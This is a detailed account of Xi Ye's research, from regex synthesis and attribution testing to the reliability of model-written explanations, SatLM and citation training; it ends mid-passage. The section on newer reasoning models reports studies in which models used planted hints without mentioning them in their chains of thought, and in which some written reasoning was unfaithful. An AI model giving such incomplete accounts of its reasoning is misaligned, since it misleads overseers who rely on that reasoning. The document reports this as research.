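# Xi Ye: studies, research and career from Tsinghua and UT Austin to Princeton and the University of Alberta

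## Tsinghua and the first years at UT Austin: writing programs from descriptions and examples (to 2021)

Xi Ye researches natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. The University of Alberta's *Xi Ye* page lists him as an assistant professor of computing science. He received a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2018 and a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) in 2024. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton between the PhD and the Alberta post, according to Durrett, his doctoral advisor.

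Most of his research concerns how language models reason and whether people can rely on the explanations they give with their answers. A language model (LM, or LLM for a large one) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris", and the same ability lets it answer questions or write. Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, means showing the model a few solved examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. For example, a prompt might list three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate.

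An explanation is text or scores offered as the reason for a model's answer. If a model labels a film review negative, the explanation could be a sentence ("the reviewer found the plot dull") or a score for how much each word influenced the label. A person can write the explanation, the model can generate it, or a separate method can compute it. A chain of thought is the set of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model might write "two boxes hold 12 eggs, the cook uses 5, 12 minus 5 is 7" before answering "7".

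Program synthesis means automatically building a program that meets a given description, set of examples or formal specification. For example, a synthesizer given the pair "Ada Lovelace" and "A.L." could build a short program that turns any name into initials. Ye's first papers as a doctoral student were on program synthesis, some years before he turned to prompting.

### Visual analysis at Tsinghua

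Ye received a B.Eng. in software engineering from Tsinghua in June 2018, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He spent the summer of 2017 as a visiting student with Qixing Huang at UT Austin, then worked on visual analysis in Shixia Liu's lab at Tsinghua until he graduated. Visual analysis software draws large datasets so that people can spot problems in them.

Its main product was DataDebugger, a tool for finding wrong labels in the data used to train machine-learning models. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, a 2019 paper with Shouxing Xiang and Ye as joint first authors, presented the tool. Labels often come from crowdworkers or from text on shopping websites, and many are wrong. One large set of clothing photographs had a reported error rate of 38.5%. Checking tens of thousands of images one at a time is tedious, so an expert using DataDebugger verifies a small number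 of "trusted items" and an algorithm uses them to correct the rest. The algorithm looks for small changes to the labels that would lead a classifier trained on them to get the trusted items right. To help the expert choose which items to verify, the tool displays a map that places similar images close together. An image is suspect if most of its neighbours have a different label, and when the map has room for only a sample, it prioritises suspect images.

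The existing correction algorithm was far too slow for interactive use. Xiang and colleagues estimated that one step, inverting a very large matrix, would take more than 100 hours on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They replaced the algorithm's classifier with a simpler one, so that the size of the matrix depended on the number of features describing each image instead of the number of images.

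In the main case study, one expert verified 306 trusted items over four rounds, and the accuracy of the labels on 37,497 clothing images rose from 61.73% to 75.02%. In a comparison run, the software picked the same number of items and the expert only checked their labels, and accuracy still reached 72.44%. Most of the gain therefore came from the propagation, and choosing items on the map added two to three points, at least for this one user.

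### The TAUR lab and the trouble with descriptions

Ye began the PhD in August 2018 in the TAUR Lab (Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning), which Greg Durrett leads. Durrett had joined UT Austin as an assistant professor in September 2017, after a PhD at Berkeley. Durrett left in 2025 and is now an associate professor at New York University, where the lab has also moved.

The first papers also involved Isil Dillig, a UT Austin computer scientist who works on program synthesis, and Qiaochu Chen, a PhD student whom Dillig and Durrett advised jointly and who is now at the University of Alberta too. The papers were about regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, the regex `[0-9]{3}` matches any string of exactly three digits. Programmers use regexes to search text and to check input such as phone numbers, but find them hard to write.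 In 2019, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow had over 200,000 posts about them.

An English description can be too ambiguous to translate directly into a regex. Ye's *Research Statement* gives the phrase "comma separated columns of two or three digits and letters", which fits several quite different regexes. It could mean that each column holds two or three characters, any of which may be a digit or a letter, or that each column holds two or three digits and then some letters. The string "12ab,345c" fits only the second reading, so a user who supplies it as a positive example (a string the regex should match) rules out the first. Negative examples, which the regex should reject, can also rule out readings.

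Examples also leave gaps. If a user lists a few valid numbers and none contains a zero, the list doesn't show whether zeros are allowed. The group therefore used both descriptions and examples. The examples were hard constraints that the regex had to satisfy, while the description was a soft constraint that made some regexes more likely than others.

### Sketches

In *Sketch-Driven Regular Expression Generation from Natural Language and Examples*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019) add a step between the description and the regex. Their running example is a real Stack Overflow post by a user who wanted to validate decimal numbers with at most 15 digits before the comma and at most 3 after it. The user wrote "comma" but meant a period, and did not make clear whether the decimal part was required. The post included eight example strings.

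First a parser turns the description into a sketch, a partial program with holes in it. For this post one sketch is, in simplified notation:

`Concat( □{digit, comma}, □{1 to 3 digits, comma} )`

It fixes the overall shape, one piece followed by another, and leaves both pieces to be filled in. The items in braces are hints. The finished piece must contain at least one of them but not necessarily all, so the mistaken "comma" does no harm.

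Next, a synthesizer tries different ways to complete the sketch. It fills each hole either with a basic element, such as a digit, or with an operator, such as "repeat", which opens new holes for its own arguments. It tries shallow programs before deeper ones and gives priority to those that use more of the hints. When a regex has no holes left, the synthesizer tests it on the examples and discards it if it misses a positive example or matches a negative one. Since it is uncertain which sketch is best, the system runs this search on the parser's 20 or 25 most probable sketches and returns the result from the highest-ranked sketch that leads to a regex consistent with the examples.

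Ye and colleagues built two parsers. One is a neural network for large datasets, and the other, for small datasets, is a grammar of about 130 handwritten rules with learned weights. Neither needs human-written sketches as training data. Given a description L and the correct regex, training can maximise log Σ p(S | L), where the sum runs over all sketches S from which the synthesizer reaches that regex.

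On two older datasets, KB13 and TURK, the best version found the right regex for 86.4% and 86.2% of descriptions. A neural translator that wrote whole regexes and then discarded those that failed the examples reached 80.1% and 84.3%. The small lead on TURK depended on sketches derived by rule from the correct answers; without them the two methods tied. Sketches also need enough examples. With four per task instead of ten, the neural sketch system reached 71.8%, behind a version of the translator at 79.5%.

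The methods differed much more on real questions. On 62 Stack Overflow posts, a translator trained on TURK and then adjusted to the posts solved none, while the grammar-based sketch system solved 31.1% with its first sketch. The paper's abstract reports 57%, which counts a post as solved if any of the top 25 sketches led to the right regex.

A companion paper, *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), with Ye as third author, introduced Regel, a tool that discards unfinished regexes early in the search. It does this partly with a solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or shows that none exist. Suppose an unfinished regex repeats some character at least k times and then matches at least one more character, and one positive example is seven characters long. Then k + 1 ≤ 7, so the tool can drop every value of k above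 6 without trying it. Regel found the intended regex in 80% of 322 tasks, after up to four rounds in which the testers added examples to rule out wrong answers. A tool that used only language found it in 43%, and a version of Regel that used only examples found it in 26%. In a study with 20 participants, mostly computer science students at one university, the success rate was 28.3% without Regel and 73.3% with it.

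### A harder test

A collection of 62 posts is too small to train a neural network, and the large datasets were unrealistic. In TURK, for example, about 15% of the regexes match no string. *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced StructuredRegex, a dataset meant to be both realistic and large enough for training.

Ye and colleagues generated 1,200 regexes from templates modelled on Stack Overflow posts. Earlier projects had asked crowdworkers to paraphrase stiff machine-written English, and the paraphrases were stiff too. For the new dataset, a program drew each regex as a figure of labelled blocks, and workers described the figure. They wrote 3,520 descriptions, on average nearly three times as long as those in TURK. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about a fifth were ambiguous, compared with 2.3% in TURK.

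Each regex came with six positive and six negative examples. Random negative examples would mostly be too obviously wrong to be of much use, so a program altered one part of the correct regex at a time and took strings that the altered version matched. One worker wrote "The sequence starts with a letter followed by 2 numbers," which could describe the whole string or only its beginning. The negative example "a123" rules out the second reading.

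The translator with a filter, which had solved 83.8% of TURK, solved 37.2% of the new dataset in the same comparison. Ye and colleagues then moved the check inside the generation process, so the system dropped a half-written regex as soon as no ending could make it fit the examples. In the detailed results, this raised accuracy from 42.6% to 48.2% on the main test set, and from 28.1% to 36.0% on descriptions by workers whose writing was absent from the training data. They estimated human performance at around 90% by inspecting 100 of the system's failures and judging which ones a person could have solved. Ye also tried 100 tasks himself and got 95 right, but he already knew what sort of regexes the dataset contained.

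### Searching for the best program

Many regexes can fit the same twelve strings, and the sketch system returned the first one its search found. In *Optimal Neural Program Synthesis from Multimodal Specifications* (2020; appeared at a conference in 2021), Ye, Chen and colleagues looked for the most probable one instead. Given a description N and examples φ, the task is to find the program P that maximises M(P | N) among all programs that satisfy φ, where M(P | N) is the probability a neural model assigns to P given N.

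Their system, OpSynth, builds a regex as a tree from the top down. At each open position, the neural model assigns a probability to every grammar rule that could go there, based on the description and the path from the root. The probability of an unfinished program is the product of the probabilities of the choices made so far. Multiplying that by the probability of the most probable rule at each open position gives an upper bound on the probability of any completion.

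The search keeps unfinished programs in a queue and always takes the one with the highest bound. Suppose a finished program with probability 0.25 reaches the front, and the next program has a bound of 0.20. No program left in the queue can be more probable, so if the finished program satisfies the examples, it is the most probable one that does, according to the model.

Before expanding a program, OpSynth also checks whether the examples already rule it out. It fills the open positions once with a pattern that matches everything and once with one that matches nothing. For example, an unfinished regex might mean "0 or something, followed by 1", with "01" as a negative example. Even if the "something" matches nothing, the regex accepts "01", so every completion will too, and OpSynth can discard them all.

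The table gives the share of StructuredRegex tasks for which each method found the intended regex, as Ye and colleagues measured it.

| Method | Main test set | Descriptions by new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only (AlphaRegex) | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Sketch-driven method | 45.2% | 29.8% |
| OpSynth's model and pruning, with an approximate search | 58.0% | 45.8% |
| OpSynth without pruning | 56.6% | 44.7% |
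| OpSynth | 60.8% | 48.8% |

Most of the gain over sketches came without the guarantee of optimality. With the same neural model and pruning, a search that kept only the 20 best candidates at each step reached 58.0%, and the exact search added about three points. Finding the optimum still mattered, because among regexes that fitted the examples, 62% of the model's top choices were equivalent to the correct answer, compared with only around 30% of those that scored just below the top.

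In all of these systems, a learned model proposes and a symbolic program checks. AlphaRegex, which has no language model to guide it, found a regex that fitted every example in 51.8% of the main test tasks, but found the intended regex in only 3.6%. A neural translator with no access to the examples got 27.8% right on the same test set. OpSynth combined the two approaches and found a regex consistent with the examples in 88.4% of tasks. In more than a quarter of all tasks, its regex passed every example but was still wrong, because the check covers only the examples the user gave. Ye, Chen, Dillig and Durrett returned to this combination in 2023 with SatLM, in which an LLM writes the specification and a solver works out the answer.

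## Testing whether explanations can be trusted (2021 to 2022)

Around 2021 Ye began to study whether explanations could show what neural models rely on when they answer questions about a text. The regex systems could check a regex against the user's examples, but there is no such check for these models' answers. A model may give the right answer for a bad reason, such as relying on a word that often appeared with that answer in the training data.

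From June to August 2021, Ye interned at Salesforce Research with Semih Yavuz as mentor. *RnG-KBQA* (Ye, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) presented a system that answers questions from a large database of facts by writing a formal query and running it. A search produces candidate queries, one language model ranks them, and another writes the final query using the top five as a guide. On the GrailQA benchmark, 68.8% of the system's queries matched the correct ones, compared with 58.1% for the best earlier system.

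### Changing the input to test an attribution

An attribution explains a model's answer by scoring how much each part of the input influenced it. For example, a model might be given descriptions of two films and correctly answer "yes" when asked whether both are documentaries. If an attribution method highlights "documentary" in both descriptions, a user will probably conclude that the model compared the two words.

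In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), Ye, Rohan Nair (an undergraduate Ye mentored) and Durrett tested such conclusions by changing the input. In the film example, they replaced one or both of the "documentary" words with "romance", which should have changed the answer to "no". The model still answered "yes" every time, so it had not compared the words, even though two established attribution methods had highlighted them.

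To measure how often this happens, the researchers begin with a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares the two properties. They write altered versions of a question's text and run the model on them to see whether the hypothesis holds. Then they try to predict the result from the attribution for the original text alone. For the yes-no questions, the prediction uses the total score of the property words:

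f = Σ sᵢ, summed over every word i in P

Here P is the set of property words (the two occurrences of "documentary") and sᵢ is the score of word i. If f is above a threshold, the method predicts that changing those words will change the answer.

The alterations had to be realistic. Many attribution methods delete or mask words, which can leave an incomplete question, and it is unclear how a model should respond to one.

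Answering a question about a text depends on matching words in the question to words in the text. Ye and colleagues therefore also tested methods that score pairs of words, including one of their own. Their method builds on an older one that uses attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on one word when it processes another. The older method scales all these weights up from zero together and tracks how the model's output changes. But the weights in later layers of the network depend on those in earlier layers, so scaling them all at once can distort the scores. Their method scales the weights one layer at a time and lets the model compute the other layers as usual.

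The table shows how often each kind of evidence led to the right prediction.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes-no questions | Two-part questions | Questions with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common result | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Best method that scores single words | 72.0% | 76.0% | 67.7% |
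| Older attention method (pairs) | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| New attention method (pairs) | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

The two-part questions tested whether the model was taking a shortcut. One asked what government position a certain woman had held. The model matched "what government position" to "United States Ambassador" in the text and mostly ignored the part of the question that identified the woman. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer. The attribution for the original text had indicated this weakness.

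The clear win for scoring pairs is on yes-no questions, but it rests on only 50 original questions, so 84% against 72% means 42 against 36. Each method also used the threshold that worked best for it on those same questions, which inflates all the scores. Scoring pairs isn't enough by itself, since another pairwise method, Archipelago, reached only 56% on the yes-no set. Shuffling the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because it had learned that answers tend to come early, and none of the attribution methods could show that.

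### Predicting a model's mistakes

If an attribution can expose bad reasoning, it might also help identify wrong answers. Ye and Durrett (2021) tested this idea in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2022. They used models whose internals the user cannot see or change. For example, a company might rent such a model online and find that it makes many more mistakes on the company's documents than on the text it was trained on.

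Their remedy was a calibrator, a small model that adjusts another model's confidence or answer so that it better matches how likely the answer is to be right. This one replaces the original confidence score with its own estimate of whether the answer is correct. It gets its evidence from LIME or SHAP, two attribution methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Both mask different sets of words, record how the model's prediction changes, and fit a simple formula to the results:

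g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

The value of zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, so φᵢ is the word's estimated contribution, or attribution.

The calibrator then adds up the attributions by type of word, so one total might cover the proper nouns in the question and another the verbs in the text. If someone asks about a stadium in Florida and "Florida" had almost no influence on the answer, the answer is suspect. Ye and Durrett trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to learn such rules from 500 examples from the new kind of text, each marked by whether the original model had got it right.

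The hardest test used SQuAD-Adv, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages to which other researchers had added misleading sentences. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for answers overlapping the correct one. When the model answered only the quarter of questions on which it was most confident, it scored 72.4. A calibrator that used the types of words but not their attributions raised this to 82.9, and adding LIME attributions raised it to 92.3.

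The attributions helped much less on ordinary changes of text than on text designed to fool the model. In the same comparison, adding them raised the score from 84.2 to 85.4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with snippets from the web, and from 80.3 to 82.6 on HotpotQA, where many questions need several steps. Fine-tuning the model on the same 500 examples worked better on SQuAD-Adv and HotpotQA, though slightly worse on TriviaQA, so it is often a better option for users who can retrain the model. The attribution method also takes a lot of computation, because every attribution requires many runs of the original model.

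### Explanations that the model writes

The 2021 paper had left out explanations written as sentences because it is hard to connect a sentence to a model's computation. By 2022 such explanations were hard to ignore, because other researchers had found that a large model solved many more arithmetic problems if the examples in its prompt included worked steps. In the talk *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye (2023) gave solve rates of 19% without the steps and 65% with them on a set of school maths problems.

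In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2022), Ye and Durrett asked whether the same technique works for reasoning about text, and whether the explanations are any good. They tested Meta's OPT-175B and three OpenAI models: GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002.

The tests used 250 examples from each of three datasets. Synth consists of artificial puzzles about who does what to whom, built so that no shortcut leads to the answer. AdvHotpot questions require two facts from a text and come with two paragraphs meant to mislead. Its test set is deliberately hard, since GPT-3 had got half of the questions wrong in an earlier run. In E-SNLI, the task is to decide from one sentence whether a second is true, false or neither. For example, "A lady is observing something" is true if the first sentence describes a woman looking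 through a microscope.

The examples in each prompt gave either answers alone, answers preceded by explanations, or answers followed by explanations. The table gives the accuracy of each type of prompt, in percent, averaged over five sets of examples.

| Dataset and prompt | OPT-175B | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth, answer only | 40.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
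| Synth, explanation then answer | 29.6 | 47.1 | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| Synth, answer then explanation | 40.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| AdvHotpot, answer only | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 77.7 |
| AdvHotpot, explanation then answer | 52.6 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 82.4 |
| AdvHotpot, answer then explanation | 43.3 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 77.2 |
| E-SNLI, answer only | 44.0 | 43.3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| E-SNLI, explanation then answer | 39.3 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
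| E-SNLI, answer then explanation | 43.4 | 48.7 | 59.4 | 69.4 |

For the three weaker models, explanations helped a little in some cases and hurt in others. InstructGPT gained four or five points on Synth and AdvHotpot by explaining first, but lost 15 on E-SNLI. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets when it explained first, including almost 15 points on Synth.

The first version of the paper, from May 2022, did not include that result, and the evidence from weaker models suggested that explanations were of little use for this kind of reasoning. The October revision added text-davinci-002 and reported that it benefited more from explanations than the weaker models did, but the gain depended on wording. When the researchers swapped the two sentences in each Synth explanation, text-davinci-002's accuracy with the explanation first was 75.3%, only about three points above its score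 without explanations. Ye's 2023 work on choosing better explanations started from this sensitivity to wording.

### Factual and consistent

Ye and Durrett judged the explanations for factuality and consistency. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the text the model was given, and consistent if a human reader judges that the answer follows from it.

One Synth puzzle that Ye used in the talk includes the facts that Stephanie is an engineer, Tiffany is a nurse, Jonathan hangs out with Stephanie, and Angela hangs out with Tiffany. The question is who hangs out with a nurse, and the correct answer is Angela. GPT-3 wrote that Jonathan hangs out with Stephanie and Stephanie is a nurse, so the answer is Jonathan. This explanation is consistent, because Jonathan would be a correct answer if Stephanie were a nurse, but it is nonfactual, because she is an engineer in the puzzle.

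The opposite also happens. In another puzzle, the model wrote that Jessica is a farmer and that Christopher helps Kelly, then concluded that Christopher helps a farmer. Both premises were in the text, but they don't support the conclusion.

Synth explanations follow a fixed pattern, so the researchers could check them automatically with regular expressions. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with its answer, but only 51.6% were factual, and the rest contradicted the text. When it explained first, 72.8% were factual and 64.8% consistent. The stronger text-davinci-002 did better, but about one in six of its explanations was nonfactual when it answered first.

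Ye and Durrett warned that such explanations could mislead users, because they are fluent and look convincing even when the answer is wrong.

### Making use of the flaws

Nonfactual explanations tended to come with wrong answers, which made them useful as a warning. The pattern was especially clear in the version of Synth with the sentences swapped, where an explanation's factuality matched the answer's correctness in 94.8% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model and whether the answer or the explanation came first. For GPT-3 and InstructGPT, consistency matched correctness only about half the time.

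On Synth, this led to a simple method of sampling several explanations with their answers and rejecting the nonfactual ones. In the nurse puzzle, the claim that Stephanie is a nurse fails the check, and a later sample that names Angela and Tiffany passes. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Real text has no fixed pattern to check, so Ye and Durrett approximated factuality by counting shared words. For each sentence E of an explanation, the score is the largest share of its words found in any one paragraph P:

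V(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|

The whole explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. This measure is crude. In one AdvHotpot example, the paragraph about Yelena Yemchuk described her as a Ukrainian professional photographer, but GPT-3 wrote "Yelena Yemchuk is a Croatian photographer". Five of those six words appear in the paragraph, so the false sentence scores 0.83.

A calibrator then combines the score with the model's own probabilities:

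p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

For E-SNLI, p lists the model's probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither", and v is the explanation's score, which is the share of its words that appear in the first sentence. W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. An ordinary calibrator of this type uses p alone. The adjustment can change which label is most probable, so it can correct an answer as well as lower the confidence in it.

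InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI rose from 56.8% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples, only 32 of which needed a human-written explanation. Adding explanations to the prompt raised accuracy to 59.4%, and a calibrator that used only the probabilities raised it to 65.4%, so the explanation score added about three points. With 32 labelled examples, the explanation score added nothing.

On AdvHotpot, the calibrator adjusted the model's confidence without changing its answers, so that the model could decline questions it was likely to get wrong. Accuracy, averaged over different shares of questions answered, rose from 59.6 with no explanations to 64.4 with explanations in the prompt, and to 68.8 with a calibrator trained on 64 examples.

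Factuality measures whether an explanation agrees with the input, not how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate explanation cannot have influenced the answer if the model wrote it afterward. An explanation written first could have influenced the answer, but the model might have reached the same answer without it.

### Written reasoning in newer models

All four models are now obsolete, and current ones often write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by inserting correct or incorrect hints about the answers into the questions. If a model used a hint, an accurate account of its reasoning would mention it.

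*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about the study, reports that when the models had used the hint, Claude mentioned it in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on a harder set of questions. A chain of thought omitting the hint that decided the answer could still pass Ye and Durrett's two tests, because its statements could all be true and the answer could follow from them.

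The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model judges the reasoning, and R1 scores much higher with a newer judge. The models could also have answered these questions without writing out any reasoning, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, returned to the idea behind the 2021 test, judging explanations by whether they help predict a model's behaviour on an altered input. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting hints. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

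Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model a record of such behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Some versions of this predictor could also use tools that read the target model's internal activity, but none of the three tools improved the predictions. These tools differed from the attribution methods Ye had tested, and in most experiments the target models' written reasoning was switched off. When the team ran their search on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the chain of thought visible, and some cases where the chain of thought was unfaithful.

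## Making explanations useful, and the end of the PhD (2022 to 2024)

The 2022 study had shown that explanations in a prompt helped unevenly, and that swapping two sentences could remove most of the gain. Researchers knew little about why. Ye studied this question during an internship at Meta AI Research from June to August 2022, where Ramakanth Pasunuru mentored him.

### Relevant but different examples

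In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022), Ye, Iyer and colleagues studied what models take from a worked example by damaging the explanations in a prompt and measuring how much accuracy fell. One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Ada Byron" gives "an". A full explanation states the last letter of each word, "a" and "n", and then joins them. The researchers left some of these intermediate results blank, replaced them with wrong ones, or removed the wording around them.

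The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models. Each cell with two figures covers two ways of leaving blanks.

| Explanations in the prompt | Joining letters, InstructGPT | School maths, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 26.5 |
| Complete and correct | 85.0 | 57.5 |
| Some results blank | 21.5 / 68.0 | 29.5 / 27.5 |
| Wrong results | 67.5 | 16.5 |
| Results without the wording | 46.5 | 45.5 |

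Both the results and the wording mattered. On the letter task, even wrong explanations were far better than none, so part of the benefit came simply from laying out the answer in steps. But on school maths, wrong explanations were worse than none.

Models could also combine partial examples. In one prompt, half of the examples left the extracted letters blank and the other half left the joining step blank. InstructGPT reached 82.0%, almost as high as with complete explanations. The effect was small on more realistic problems. On maths problems that needed both addition and multiplication, text-davinci-002 scored about 50% with examples of only one operation and 52.0% with a mixture of the two.

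This suggested choosing examples that resemble the new question but differ from one another. Ye and colleagues used a rule from a 1998 method for ranking search results. Given a question q and a set T of examples already chosen, it picks the example e with the highest value of

λ S(q, e) − (1 − λ) max S(e, t), over every t in T

S measures similarity, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. If λ is 0.5, an example with similarity 0.9 to the question and 0.8 to one already chosen scores 0.05. Another with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.20, so the rule picks the second example even though it is less similar to the question.

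The researchers tested the rule on school maths, commonsense questions and E-SNLI, choosing eight examples from a pool of 512. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code, and a similarity measure that took little compute, average accuracy was 71.3% for random examples, 72.8% for the most similar examples and 74.7% for the rule. When the researchers used the large model to measure similarity, the most similar examples reached 74.7%, and adding variety raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The researchers wanted examples that show different reasoning skills, and variety is only an indirect measure of that.

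### Searching for better explanations

In *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Ye and Durrett (2023) kept the examples in a prompt fixed and tried 16 random combinations of explanations for them. Accuracy on E-SNLI ranged from 60.3% to 80.1%, compared with 71.8% for explanations written by crowdworkers.

Their method for finding good combinations starts from one human-written explanation per example. It leaves out one example at a time, and the model answers that example's question 40 times with the others as its prompt. The method keeps the explanations that end in the known answer and rejects the rest. In the 2023 talk, Ye illustrated this step with a question about how many toys Charlie and Dianna have together if Charlie has 4 and Dianna has twice as many. The method would keep an explanation that says Dianna has 8 toys and the two have 12 together,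 and reject one that stops at 8.

With eight explanations for each of eight examples, there are nearly 17 million combinations. Ye and Durrett needed more questions with answers to compare them, but they assumed that the user had only the questions. So they had the model answer 256 new questions with 48 random combinations and used the most common answer to each question as its label. These labels can be wrong, because a mistake that the model makes with most combinations becomes the label.

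Running even one combination on all 256 questions is expensive, so two cheaper scores narrow the field:

- One-shot accuracy measures how often the model agrees with the machine-made labels when its prompt contains a single example with one candidate explanation. A combination's score is the sum over its explanations.
- One-shot likelihood measures how probable the model finds the other examples' explanations and answers after seeing that one example. It needs no new questions.

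The method then takes the combinations that rank highest on either score, tests them on the machine-labelled questions and keeps the best one. The whole process took as much computation as testing 50 combinations in full.

With code-davinci-002, the selected explanations raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.0% on school maths, from 77.0% to 83.0% on commonsense questions, and from 75.2% to 82.8% on E-SNLI. On StrategyQA, which has yes-no questions that need several steps, accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 71.6%. One-shot accuracy was of no use there, because the model usually did worse than guessing with only one example in the prompt.

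The gains also shrank when the model answered each question many times and the most common answer was used. With 40 answers per question, the selected explanations raised the score on school maths by about one point. But the search only has to be run once, and the finished prompt takes no more computation to use than an ordinary one.

Ye and Durrett noted that the selected explanations did not always look better to people. The search selects explanations by whether they help the model answer correctly, which may have little to do with how clear they are to a reader.

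### Letting a solver do the reasoning

Even with a well-chosen explanation, the model still has to plan the solution and carry it out. Other researchers had already had the model write a program so that a computer could carry out the solution. In May 2023, *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) moved the planning to the computer as well. Ye's co-authors, Chen, Dillig and Durrett, had all worked on the regex papers.

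Suppose two numbers add up to 3, the first is 1 more than the second, and the question asks for the first number minus 2. A model that writes a program has to work out a procedure, such as subtracting 1 from 3, halving the result to get the second number, and going on from there. With SatLM, the model only writes down what the problem states:

`x + y = 3`
`x - y = 1`
`solve(x - 2)`

A solver called Z3 finds that x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0. In general, the solver looks for a value a such that

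∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

where Φ is the set of constraints, V is all the variables in them, and Q is the quantity the question asks for. In words, Q must equal a whenever the constraints hold. Constraints can also express logical rules, such as "everyone who visits Austin eats a banana", so one solver can handle puzzles as well as arithmetic.

The table compares three kinds of few-shot prompt with code-davinci-002, in percent of problems solved with one attempt each.

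| Problems | Chain of thought | Program | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM) | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM problems with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra textbooks | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Logical proofs (ProofWriter) | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |
| Rules with implicit knowledge (BoardgameQA) | 60.7 | – | 79.4 |

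SatLM beat programs by 26 points on systems of equations, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 23%. It had no advantage on ordinary school maths, where the wording of a problem often suggests the order of the steps. The team did not test programs on the last two datasets because Python has no built-in support for logical inference.

Part of the benefit came from writing down the constraints. When the model wrote them and then solved them itself in a chain of thought, it got 54.5% of the systems of equations right, 8 points more than with an ordinary chain of thought. Using the solver added another 15 points.

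SatLM also did well on StructuredRegex, the dataset from Ye's earlier work. The model wrote constraints on the text of the regex, and the system discarded results that failed the user's examples. With 40 attempts per task, it found the intended regex 59.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for OpSynth.

### When the model misreads the problem

SatLM's solver guarantees that the answer follows from the constraints, but the constraints may not match the problem. In the 2022 study's terms, SatLM's explanations are consistent but not always factual.

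One problem described a dog 30 inches long, with a tail half as long as its body and a head one sixth as long as its body. The correct tail length is 9 inches, since the body is 18 and the head is 3. The model treated "body" as the whole dog, which made the tail 15 inches and the head 5. It also wrote that the tail and head together make up the dog's length. Since 15 and 5 do not add to 30, the solver reported a contradiction and gave no answer.

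The solver can also detect missing information. In another problem, the sum and product of two people's ages added up to 131, but the model left out the 131. Many ages then fitted the constraints, so the solver reported that the answer was ambiguous.

Other misreadings contain no such clue. If the model had left out the line about the tail and head making up the whole dog, the remaining constraints would have been compatible, and the solver would have returned 15 inches. On the systems of equations, Ye and colleagues found that SatLM returned no answer for 10.0% of problems and a wrong answer for 20.6%, so about two thirds of its failures went unnoticed. Still, when SatLM gave an answer, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for programs.

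SatLM made only one pass and did not repair contradictory specifications. The team suggested returning the solver's error report to the model so that it could try again.

### Training a model to cite its sources

From May to August 2023, Ye was an intern at Google Cloud AI Research, mentored by Sercan Arik and Ruoxi Sun. The project there dealt with claims that a solver cannot check, such as statements about history. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents AGREE, a method that trains models to cite a passage for each sentence of an answer and to point out unsupported sentences.

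The training data needs no human-written answers. For each question, a search engine retrieves five passages and the model writes several answers. A second model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, then links each sentence to the passage that supports it best, or marks it as unsupported if none does. The score of an answer with n sentences is

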